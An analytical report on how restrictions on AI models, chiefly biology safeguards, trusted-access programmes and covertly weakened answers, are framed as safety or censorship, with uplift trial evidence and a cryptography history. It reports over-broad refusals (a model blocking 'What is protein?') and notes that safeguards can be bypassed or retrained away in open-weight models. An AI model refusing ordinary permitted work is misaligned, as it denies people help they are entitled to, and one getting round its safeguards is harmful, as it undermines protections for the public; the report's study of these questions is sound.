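# Safety Measure or Scientific Censorship: How Restrictions on AI Models Are Framed and Received

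## What is restricted, and what the two framings say

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models train chatbots to decline certain requests, offer some of their strongest models only to vetted customers, and occasionally withhold a model or a research finding. They say these limits protect against serious misuse, above all biological weapons and attacks on computer systems. Many people who run into the limits call them censorship, and some suspect they are a form of advertising. In this report, a restriction means any deliberate limit on what a model will do, who may use it, or what anyone publishes about it.

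In 2026 a virologist in Taiwan asked an OpenAI model whether the acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus multiplies there. The virologist received a notice instead of an answer. According to the notice, OpenAI takes "special care" with biological requests that could pose security risks, and eligible researchers can apply for "Trusted Access".

Someone who shares OpenAI's worry would call this a safeguard. They would argue that a model that can reason about how viruses multiply could help the rare person who wants to make one more dangerous, that no filter can identify who is typing, and that losing one answer does a virologist little harm. On the help page for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI describes its approach as conservative, says it puts safety first, and concedes that it can create "high friction" for researchers.

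The two accounts agree on what happened, but the virologist framed it differently in a thread on OpenAI's user forum titled *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. The virologist wrote that the filter had reacted only to the words "virus" and "replication", that the university had no institutional account through which to apply, and that OpenAI was cutting off scientists who pay for their own subscriptions. The claim about keywords is a guess, since the notice did not explain what had set off the filter. Another researcher in the thread complained that a few were monopolising biology.

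### Dual use and uplift

Developers justify most of their restrictions by dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can be used for good or harm. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anyone who saw only their laboratory requests would have seen people purifying a toxin.

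Dual use alone does not justify a limit, because a would-be attacker may find the same facts in a library. The developer also has to show uplift, meaning the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from the model beyond what other sources give. In harmless work too, a model helps a generalist a great deal if it lets them plan like a specialist, but it does little for a biologist if it only recites a plant disease textbook they already own.

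Anthropic tested something close to this for its *System Card* (2026), which reports its safety tests of Claude Fable 5 and the sister model Claude Mythos 5. Three plant pathologists and three general microbiologists each worked with an expert in using language models, and had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an imagined engineered strain of the rice blast fungus. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. This is good evidence that the model can close a gap in expertise, though it comes from only six teams. Because every team had the model, the test could not show how well the generalists would have done with a search engine. Anthropic ran separate uplift trials to measure that, one of which compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet.

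### The kinds of restriction

Restrictions widen from what a model learns, through what it will answer and for whom, to what outsiders may read.

The earliest restriction applies to the training data, from which the developer leaves out dangerous material so that the model never learns it. Makers of biological models, which learn from protein or DNA sequences instead of prose, have favoured this method. As Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the makers of the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and those of the protein model ESM3-open left out a large set of viral proteins. Many such models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify them, so users could remove a filter added after training.

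Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out data by training protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins, by a margin that grew with model size, and about as well as the others on everything else. Further training on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance, at a cost of about 80 dollars in computing even for the largest model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) likewise found that language models trained without text on dual-use biology kept their general ability. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile retraining, but Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such retraining would cost under 100 dollars for someone who already has suitable data.

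Developers choose which subjects to remove from training data before a model is released, and users cannot see that choice. A model trained without material on a virus answers questions about it badly because it lacks the knowledge, and users cannot tell from the answer that the gap was deliberate. Documentation does not always help. Anthropic's account of the training data for Fable 5, for example, mentions filtering but does not name any subject the company removed.

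In refusal training, which comes later, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, often using human ratings, until it declines similar ones on its own. Users can see an outright refusal, but they may not notice when a model answers only part of a question. Each developer decides which requests its models should decline. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist working on a vaccine against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged in Nigeria, reports that ChatGPT and Claude restricted their help while the Chinese model DeepSeek continued to help with the design. This is one person's experience, and it leaves open whether trained refusals or separate filters caused the restrictions.

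Those separate filters are safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block the ones they flag as dangerous. Anthropic writes the rules for its biology classifier in a document it calls a constitution, uses them to prepare training examples, and retrains the classifier when the rules change. When the classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to a less capable model, which is called a fallback, and Anthropic's apps show a notice naming the model that answered. For programmers who connect their own software to the model, the system blocks the request and gives the category of reason, unless they have turned the fallback on.

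A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (Understanding AI) describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after its release and getting the weaker model instead. Such a result can happen even when the safeguards work as intended, because Anthropic deliberately has them block more than the content that worries it. *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes a notice shown to users in July that described the safeguards as "intentionally broad".

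Anthropic wants its classifier to block dual-use work such as professional virology, whoever asks. The company therefore counts blocking an honest virologist as correct, though the virologist would surely consider it a mistake. Any figure for false positives depends on which definition is used.

Silent weakening makes a model's answers worse without telling the user. At launch, Fable 5 did this for requests that looked like work on building frontier language models. The methods Anthropic listed included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, and light retraining. The system card disclosed the policy, but users could not learn whether it had affected their own work. Anthropic withdrew the secrecy within days, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*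 (2026) offers a plausible motive for the secrecy, which is that attackers can learn from a visible block which attempts fail. It also points out that people who cannot see a block cannot report a mistaken one, so the developer loses complaints that would help it improve the filter.

Under trusted access, restrictions depend on who the user is rather than what they request, and vetted users get a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic, for instance, offers the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, and to selected partners as Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations for information about themselves and their intended uses. OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life-sciences model, in April 2026 in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*. The model has been open to eligible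 organisations worldwide since September, but the company's help page, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, says that buying a subscription does not bring access.

The developer usually decides whom to admit, though Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a biology programme that the company set up with the US government. Outside users can see that the programme exists, but can see little of how the developer compares applicants. That is presumably why Carter, in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, recommends transparent and consistently applied criteria, with stricter access for riskier tools and a balance between security and equitable access. The virologist in Taiwan was not admitted because they had no institutional account.

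A developer can also hold back a whole model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos because of its skill at hacking. Since the public can't try such a model, outsiders have to rely largely on the developer's account of the danger. Governments can also restrict access. After a US export control order of 12 June 2026, Anthropic abruptly disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then restored Fable 5 for some users around the start of July.

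The widest restriction is on findings, and scientists and journals share the decision. Microsoft researchers had found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on their orders. In *When AI Meets Biology*, Microsoft recounts that the researchers delayed publication until the companies had widely adopted a fix, and that the journal *Science* then accepted a tiered arrangement for the hazardous details. Outsiders see nothing during such a delay, but once the paper is published they can read it and see that something has been left out.

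### How a frame works

The two accounts of the virologist's question differ in what communication scholars call their "frame". In *Frame Analysis* (1974), the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word for the understanding people use to decide what is going on in a situation. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, applied the idea to texts. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame defines a problem, diagnoses its cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. His example is American news during the cold war, which presented foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

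Selection can sway people who know all the facts. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease that would kill 600 people. Asked to choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent of subjects chose the certainty. When other subjects read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths, only 22 percent chose the certain option, now described as 400 people dying. Omission matters as much. Calling the virologist's notice a safeguard leaves out the unanswered question, while the word "censorship" omits the person OpenAI built the filter to stop.

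A single word can also convey a frame, so that calling a restriction a "safeguard" or "censoring" takes a position on it. But safety work sometimes uses the language of censorship too. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for refusals on biological risk, describes the challenge as refusing dangerous information without "over-censoring" beneficial knowledge.

Entman's functions can be identified in the safety framing, the censorship framing, and the marketing reading, according to which a developer stresses danger to advertise its product's power.

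| | Safety framing | Censorship framing | Marketing reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | A capable model could help someone cause a catastrophe | Scientists cannot get answers to legitimate questions | The public takes a sales pitch for a warning |
| Cause | Dual-use knowledge, and attackers who pose as researchers | A few companies that decide who may ask, and crude filters | The developer's commercial interest |
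| Moral judgement | Some frustration is a fair price for safety | To keep knowledge from honest researchers is wrong | To trade on fear is dishonest |
| Remedy | Block broadly, refine the filters, vet users | Open the models, or limit only what is truly hazardous | Discount the warnings and ask for outside evidence |

Few speakers fit neatly into one framing. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, comes close to the censorship framing when he calls Anthropic "anti-science" in a post that Goldman quotes. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist partly blames the company's own rhetoric, because its chief executive had compared advanced AI to nuclear weapons shortly before the government stepped in. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that silent weakening had raised the status of the argument that AI safety is "hype" to excuse monopoly.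 This is a sharper version of the marketing reading, concerned more with shutting out rivals than with advertising.

Many critics accept the problem described in the safety framing and object only to the remedy. The researcher who opened the forum thread accepts the need for safeguards around dangerous biology. An American doctoral student in the same thread proposes what amounts to trusted access for individuals, based on yearly background checks, proof of training and a look at publications. Anthropic admits that its launch settings would frustrate legitimate biologists.

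### Trust as three judgements

How a restriction affects trust in a developer depends on what trust means. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting that party to do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. This definition suits AI users, who cannot watch a developer's filters at work.

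Such trust rests on three judgements that can change independently. Ability is competence within a domain, so confidence in a developer's coding tools need not extend to its grasp of virology. Goodwill, which Mayer and colleagues call benevolence, is the belief that the trusted party wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the belief that the trusted party keeps to principles that person finds acceptable, and it depends heavily on whether the party's actions match its words.

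One restriction can therefore push the judgements in opposite directions. Somebody who fears an engineered epidemic may see the blocked virology question as a sign of goodwill, while the virologist saw it as incompetence. A limit that protects the public may also look like indifference to the researcher it stops. Silent weakening might have been a more effective defence against attackers, but it drew accusations of bad faith that an open refusal would have been less likely to provoke. The marketing reading concerns the company's motive. People believe a speaker less when the speaker stands to gain by lying, so they may doubt a company that sells the product it calls dangerous, even when its warning is true.

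Mayer and colleagues wrote about trust between two specific parties inside an organisation, so applying their model to a company with millions of users is a stretch. Their distinction between trust and cooperation still applies easily, because people often cooperate with a party they do not trust when they have no alternative. A biologist who keeps paying for an AI model that blocks half of their work may have found nothing better, and subscription numbers would not distinguish this from trust.

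## The arguments for restriction and against it

People who argue over whether a question should have been blocked often agree on more than they realize. Listing the premises of the argument behind each framing shows where they disagree.

### The case for restriction

1. The model gives real uplift to someone who wants to cause harm.
2. The worst of that harm would be catastrophic, and nobody could reverse it.
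3. A developer cannot read a person's intent from a request.
4. Delaying honest work costs less than a disaster.

A developer that accepts all this will block dangerous subjects for everyone until it can tell its users apart. Anthropic made nearly this argument in August 2026, when it explained why it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It said that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone, on every subject, by weeks or months.

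The argument for restriction depends on models giving would-be attackers more help than they could get elsewhere, and early tests found little such gain. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant gain over internet access alone. It also cites an exercise at the think tank RAND in which attack plans written with a language model were not significantly more viable than plans written without one.

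Both exercises tested planning on paper. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.) They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others also had the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Without a protocol, participants had to work out how to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus, and to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Together these core tasks model making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

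Four of the 77 people who had models finished all three tasks, as did five of the 76 who did not. On growing cells, the task where the models seemed to help most, 69 percent succeeded with a model and 55 percent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group also got further through almost every intermediate step.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the best evidence against the uplift premise, but it is weaker than its headline numbers make it look. They had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of producing a significant result if a model doubled the odds of finishing. In an analysis added after the results were in, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A huge effect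 is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is still possible. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as a worst-case estimate.

One explanation for why the models helped so little is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, which comes only from practice. Participants in both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, as saying that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found a good deal of wrong advice. A mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of joining them, while a 2026 model recommended the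 right ones. How long the trial's result holds depends on which explanation matters more, because better models correct wrong advice but don't give novices practical skill. Only a repeat of the trial could show how much bad advice contributed, since novices can still make mistakes when following correct advice.

The evidence for uplift is much stronger for work on a computer, where manual skill matters less. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues gave novices up to 13 hours on problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. Even here, users limited how well the models performed. On a test of 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, leading experts averaged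 22 percent on the portions they took, novices with models scored 28 percent, and the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 percent, according to the Hindustan Times.

### The trial against Anthropic's statement

In August 2026, six months after Hong and colleagues published their trial, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning capabilities the actor could not find elsewhere. This does not contradict the trial, which tested models a year older and measured beginners' lab work. Anthropic's June system card had referred to "well-resourced threat actors", who can hire skilled lab workers.

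They also differ in how far an outsider can check them. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure before the trial began, kept the assessors from knowing which group a sample came from, and published the failures along with the other results. In its August post, Anthropic cited its own capability assessments without giving figures. The system card includes several tests, among them the small ones with plant pathologists and chemists, but Anthropic's verdict there was more cautious. It judged that the model fell short of its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic explained in its September system card for Fable 5.1 that a model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could stand in for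 the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

A model that cannot replace a rare expert may still greatly speed up a well-funded team. The public evidence supports this kind of speedup better than it supports the stronger claim that models give such teams "capabilities they could not find anywhere else."

Hong and colleagues suspect that trained people get more from a model because they can spot a wrong answer and know what to ask next. If so, a trial on beginners will understate the help that a disaffected microbiologist could get. Nobody appears to have run a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists. One of the people who ran the novice trial gives three reasons in a piece for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Experts are harder to recruit than undergraduates, success at novel research is harder to score than success at an established protocol, and the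 work needs closer oversight. The novice trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took four people more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running.

The result changed informed opinion slightly. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict it. Their median guess was that 27 percent of the model group would finish, but only 5 percent did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median guess of 40 percent. The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. After they learned the result, 26 lowered that estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

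### Catastrophe, intent and delay

Few critics deny that an engineered epidemic would be a catastrophe, but a better objection may be that this danger comes from only part of biology. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, distinguish germs that spread from person to person from toxins and germs that do not, whose damage is self-limiting. They want evaluators to deal with pandemic-scale risks first and to use "a scalpel rather than an ax". The danger of an epidemic supports blocking work on making a virus more transmissible. It gives much weaker support for blocking toxicology, which Fable 5 still did after the August update. Past attacks support the same distinction. Wheeler (2025), in *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, recalls the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, and a religious commune that gave 751 people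 food poisoning in Oregon in 1984. Both attacks used natural or barely modified germs, and neither could have become a pandemic. Wheeler adds that experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic germ at all. The best reply is that past attacks are a poor guide to the worst case, because it would be unprecedented.

The developers are mostly right about intent. Scientists have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it, and, as Wheeler notes, the materials and methods for weapons overlap with those for medicine and farming, so a filter that checks only the text will confuse them. But developers can also consider who the user is, as they do in trusted access programs. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives life science professionals models with looser biology safeguards.

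Identity checks may also fail against sophisticated actors. Anthropic warns that such actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could presumably also supply a laboratory address and a list of publications. Identity checks would stop amateurs more reliably, but the 2025 models gave amateurs little help with hands-on laboratory work.

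The remaining claim is that delay does less harm than disaster. This is true, but it doesn't settle whether to restrict, because the delay is certain and the disaster is not. For the argument to work, *Δp* × *H* must be greater than *C*, where *Δp* is how much the restriction lowers the chance of disaster, *H* is the harm the disaster would do, and *C* is the harm from the lost work. Parry and colleagues' survey allows a rough estimate of the expected harm. They asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found 25 percent of the model group succeeding, against 5 percent of the internet group. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Multiplying the difference by the 100,000 deaths in the survey's definition of an outbreak gives about 400 expected deaths over the year from uplift of that size, or more if the outbreak were larger.

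The calculation is unreliable. No single company's filter would remove the whole increase, and the actual trial found nothing close to a fivefold effect. Nobody seems to have estimated *C*. Before the result, a quarter of the forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005 percent or lower and a quarter put it at 1 percent or higher, a two-hundredfold spread. Someone near the top of that range can defend very broad filters, while someone near the bottom will struggle to defend any, and both would be reasoning correctly.

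METR's post suggests a way to handle this uncertainty. A company that runs a model on its own servers can release it, wait for trial results and tighten the safeguards if the results look bad. A few months of higher risk may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely. The company cannot tighten safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded. The post also recommends building safeguards before any trial shows a need for them, because filters take months to develop and customers' complaints help improve them. This is a good argument for having filters ready, but a weaker one for setting them as broadly as possible from the first day.

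### The case against restriction

1. Almost everyone who asks about dangerous biology has a legitimate reason.
2. The knowledge is available elsewhere, so a limit barely hinders an attacker.
3. Defenders and patients lose the help that the limit withholds.
4. The people who decide answer to nobody outside the company, and they have an interest in the outcome.

Nobody disputes that most users are honest, so even an accurate filter can block far more honest users than dangerous ones. Suppose that one biology user in 100,000 means harm, and that a filter stops 99 percent of such people while wrongly blocking 1 percent of the rest. It will block about 1,000 honest users for each dangerous one. (These numbers are invented, not measured false positive rates.) A defender of filters can reply that this is a fair trade if a block delays each honest user by a minute and a missed attacker destroys a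 city. That reply is reasonable for a student who asks about cell division, but weak for virologists, whose whole subject falls in the blocked area and who therefore lose the model's help on most of their work.

The argument that restricted information is already available applies better to facts than to advice. The facts are mostly public, and the internet group in the novice trial did about as well as the model group. Patient, tailored advice is scarcer, and developers say that is what they are restricting. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model to drop its refusals, which weakens the developers' case. The anonymous biologist who wrote for Cremieux argues that, because Chinese models exist, American limits would delay access to frontier capabilities by less than a year.

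Even if that is right, the limits still have some value. A developer that restricts each new model keeps attackers some months behind the frontier for as long as the open models trail. Governments and companies can use those months to build defences. Wheeler describes one, the screening of DNA orders. The United States has required it of suppliers to federally funded buyers, and the United Kingdom has issued guidance on it. Safety advocates can also argue that if open-weight models undo everyone else's precautions and nobody can recall them, that may be a reason to restrict those models too.

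Still, the premise has force in two respects. Scientists whom one company blocks may move to an open model that nobody monitors, as the Lassa vaccine researcher did in part, and the developer then loses customers and can no longer see misuse. Filters also let some dual-use information through. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a comparison of the two novice trials published in February, reports that nearly 90 percent of participants in the computer-based trial had little difficulty getting such information despite the models' safeguards. Fable 5's much stricter launch settings came later, so this does not show that filters must fail, but it does mean that a company cannot justify a filter's drawbacks just by pointing out that it has one.

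Restrictions can harm patients and defenders by blocking useful research. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. Scientific American describes the kind of work at stake, an AI-driven system that ran more than 36,000 tests in two months and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40 percent compared with an earlier benchmark. The loss is reduced because blocked requests to Fable 5 go to a weaker but still capable model. It also depends on uplift, or how much models help people do biology. The more they help, the more attackers can gain from them and the more patients lose when a company blocks them.

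Cremieux's biologist argues that drug development depends on slow experiments that reasoning cannot replace, but also that rules like Fable 5's could hold back a technology that would greatly speed up new therapies. Both can be true if the benefit is decades away, but the first point makes the second much less urgent. Anthropic has the opposite problem. It says AI's greatest opportunity is in biology and medicine, which implies that the work it blocks is very valuable. The biologist's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. All technology is dual-use, the biologist writes, so anyone who wants a special limit on one technology should show that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad.

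### Interested judges

The complaint that the people who decide on restrictions are unaccountable is partly about their motives, and motives are easy to misuse in an argument. A company may gain from a claim that is true. The sensible response is to have the claim checked independently, as a patient might get a second opinion when the doctor owns the pharmacy.

A company's conflict of interest affects how strong its claims are as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a model is dangerous. If the company would announce danger 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 60 percent of the time when it is not, its announcement should raise the listener's estimate only to 60 percent. An outside tester who reports real danger equally often but raises a false alarm only 10 percent of the time would raise the estimate to 90 percent. These figures are illustrative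 too, but they show why the remedy for a conflict of interest is to find a more reliable source. Disbelieving the company outright would discard the little information its announcement provides.

The conflict of interest also varies with the restriction, and is sharpest in Fable 5's limits on work towards new frontier models. Anthropic says it worries that it might speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without matching safeguards. In the same passage of the system card, it notes that using Claude to develop competing models already violates its terms of service. The limit therefore serves both public safety, as the company sees it, and its market position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each counted. For biology, the company's interests are mixed. Blocking biologists annoys paying customers, which makes the company's worry more believable, but talk of danger may also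 advertise the product. Developers also have reasons to play down danger. A finding that a model falls below the higher threshold makes the model easier to release, so the finding deserves the same outside scrutiny as a warning.

Critics of restriction also have interests. A biologist who wants to use the strongest model is not neutral about its filter, and readers cannot check the interests of an anonymous critic.

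Outside checks can be useful even when industry helps fund them. The novice trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that also had a representative on the trial's advisory board. Hong and colleagues report that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the advance registration and blinded scoring protect the result better than a promise would. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab is a harder case. According to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it will receive 100 million pounds from the government and up to 200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is meant to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A public body that depends on the developers as partners may learn a great deal from them, but it is badly placed to inspect them.

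Some safety researchers and some advocates of open science make similar demands for different reasons. In its post, METR asks for transparent methods, predictions registered in advance and regular trials, perhaps two a year. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), who worry about scientists suppressing scientific findings, ask in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* for transparent measures of the supposed harm, audits of the people who make the decisions, and forecasting tournaments to test whether experts overestimate danger. The survey by Parry and colleagues was close to such a tournament, and the experts in it overestimated how much the models would help.

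Both sides have reason to want restrictions to be visible. Safety researchers need to see what a filter blocks to know whether it stops the right things, and defenders of open inquiry want the people a decision affects to be able to see and contest it. The agreement ends when openness becomes a hazard, since a full account of what a filter catches would help someone get past it. Even Hong and colleagues had an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security weigh the risks of publishing, and the board authorised publication.

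### Whether "censorship" is the right word

In its oldest sense, censorship is suppression by a state. A company's refusal to answer a virologist does not fit this definition, because the virologist can still ask elsewhere and publish. The US export control order of June 2026 comes closest, because a government cut people off from a tool, though it did not forbid them any idea.

Clark and colleagues define scientific censorship much more widely, as any effort to keep a scientific idea from an audience "for reasons other than low scientific quality". The censor can be a government, a university, a journal, a colleague or the scientists themselves, acting out of caution. The motive can be good, such as protecting third parties from harm, and the act counts even if it keeps an idea from only part of its audience. Blocking a sound answer about viral replication because it might help an attacker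 fits this definition almost exactly. It is less clear that every refusal does, because a model that declines to design a protein is withholding labour, which may not count as an idea.

Trusted access is also an awkward fit for the term "censorship" because it sorts people. Clark and colleagues distinguish censorship, which targets ideas whatever their quality, from discrimination, which targets people whatever their merit. A trusted access programme lets some biologists ask questions that others may not. If it selects them by real qualifications, it is neither censorship nor discrimination, but if the test is whether their university has an account, the complaint is closer to discrimination than to censorship.

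*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) gives the narrowest definition of censorship. It counts a model's refusal as censorship only when the model refuses because the subject is politically sensitive. The researchers built 3,600 prompts from censored tweets and a list of questions sensitive in China. To separate political refusals from safety refusals, they then replaced each prompt with a mild one that asked only whether the model could answer questions about the topic. They counted refusals of these mild prompts as censorship, and found it to some extent in most of the seven models they tested.

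| Restriction | Suppression by a state | Clark and colleagues | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking virology questions | No, unless a government orders it | Yes | No |
| Leaving dangerous biology out of training data | No | Yes, where it keeps ideas from users | No |
| Silently weakening help with building models | No | Doubtful, as it withholds labour | No |
| Trusted access | No | Partly, as it sorts people | No |
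| Holding back a whole model | No | Doubtful, as it withholds a tool | No |
| The export control order | The closest case | Doubtful, as it withholds a tool | No |
| Delaying a hazardous finding | No, if scientists and journals decide | Yes | No |
| Refusing a question about a banned protest | Yes, if the law requires it | No, as the idea is not scientific | Yes |

Yadav and colleagues do not count any of the limits on biology, but their method would be useful there. Asking a model whether it can answer questions about enteroviruses, without requesting anything else, would show whether a filter reacts to the task or only to the topic. A filter that blocks "What is protein?" is clearly reacting only to the topic.

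Much of the heated disagreement comes from using Clark and colleagues' broad definition of censorship with the moral force of state censorship. They do not condemn everything they call censorship. They allow that it may be reasonable to weigh harms before spreading work that raises the risk of a pandemic or a nuclear war, so long as somebody measures the harm openly. *Reply to Darlow and Gray* (Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) answers critics who thought such limits necessary to protect vulnerable groups by pointing out that no data yet exist on the harms and benefits. A biologist can therefore correctly call a blocked answer censorship in their sense, but must still show that the block was wrong. Their definition was made for journals and universities, and it fits most easily where scientists or editors withhold an existing finding.

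## Scientific findings kept from publication

Governments and scientists argued about withholding findings long before there were AI models to restrict. In two well-documented disputes, an arm of the US government asked academics to hold back finished work, and in both the academics eventually published it.

### Cryptography, 1977 to 1982

Until university researchers began to publish serious work in the mid-1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones, did most of the cryptography research in the United States. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology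 (MIT) developed a working scheme, now called RSA after their initials. They offered to mail their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference on information theory. He warned that presenting cryptographic papers to foreigners without an export licence could be illegal, because American law classed ciphers as munitions. The NSA later said that Meyer had written as a private citizen. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper while its lawyers studied the question, then resumed some months later. At the conference, Hellman presented two students' papers while the students stood beside him, because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

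Secrecy orders had more force. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one after applying for a patent on a cipher device. The order, issued under a 1951 law, forbade him to discuss his invention and carried the threat of prison. Some inventors in Seattle received the same kind of order for a voice scrambler. The university protested, newspapers covered the dispute, and the government lifted both orders within the year.

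The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then argued his case in public, which was unusual for the head of a secret agency. In a speech in January 1979, he said that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology would seriously damage the government's ability to gather intelligence and protect its own secrets. He spoke of national security and of a "dialogue" with academics, who responded by invoking academic freedom and "prior restraint", the legal term for a government forbidding publication in advance.

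In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that it was unconstitutional to use the arms-export rules to stop scientists from publishing their own cryptographic ideas. Outsiders learned of this advice only in 1980, through hearings in Congress, so researchers faced the legal threat for about two years without knowing of it.

Funding was another way to influence what was published. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman it would not pay for part of a project because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman objected publicly because a funder can set conditions on publication.

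The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its members came from universities and scientific societies, and the NSA's general counsel took part. In February 1981 the group proposed a trial in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication, the agency would request any changes it wanted, and a small advisory committee would hear disagreements. Authors could decline to take part or ignore the agency's requests. Davida, a member of the group, published a dissent. He thought restraints would damage research that businesses and citizens needed to protect their own data, and that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

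Some researchers cooperated with the scheme and others ignored it, and it faded during the 1980s. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that researchers in other fields, including computing, lasers and crop forecasting, should accept similar reviews. He warned that otherwise a "tidal wave" of public anger would lead to laws they liked less, but that anger did not come. That September, a National Academy of Sciences panel recommended that most university research stay open, with narrow controls for a few "gray areas", and a 1985 presidential directive adopted much the same principle.

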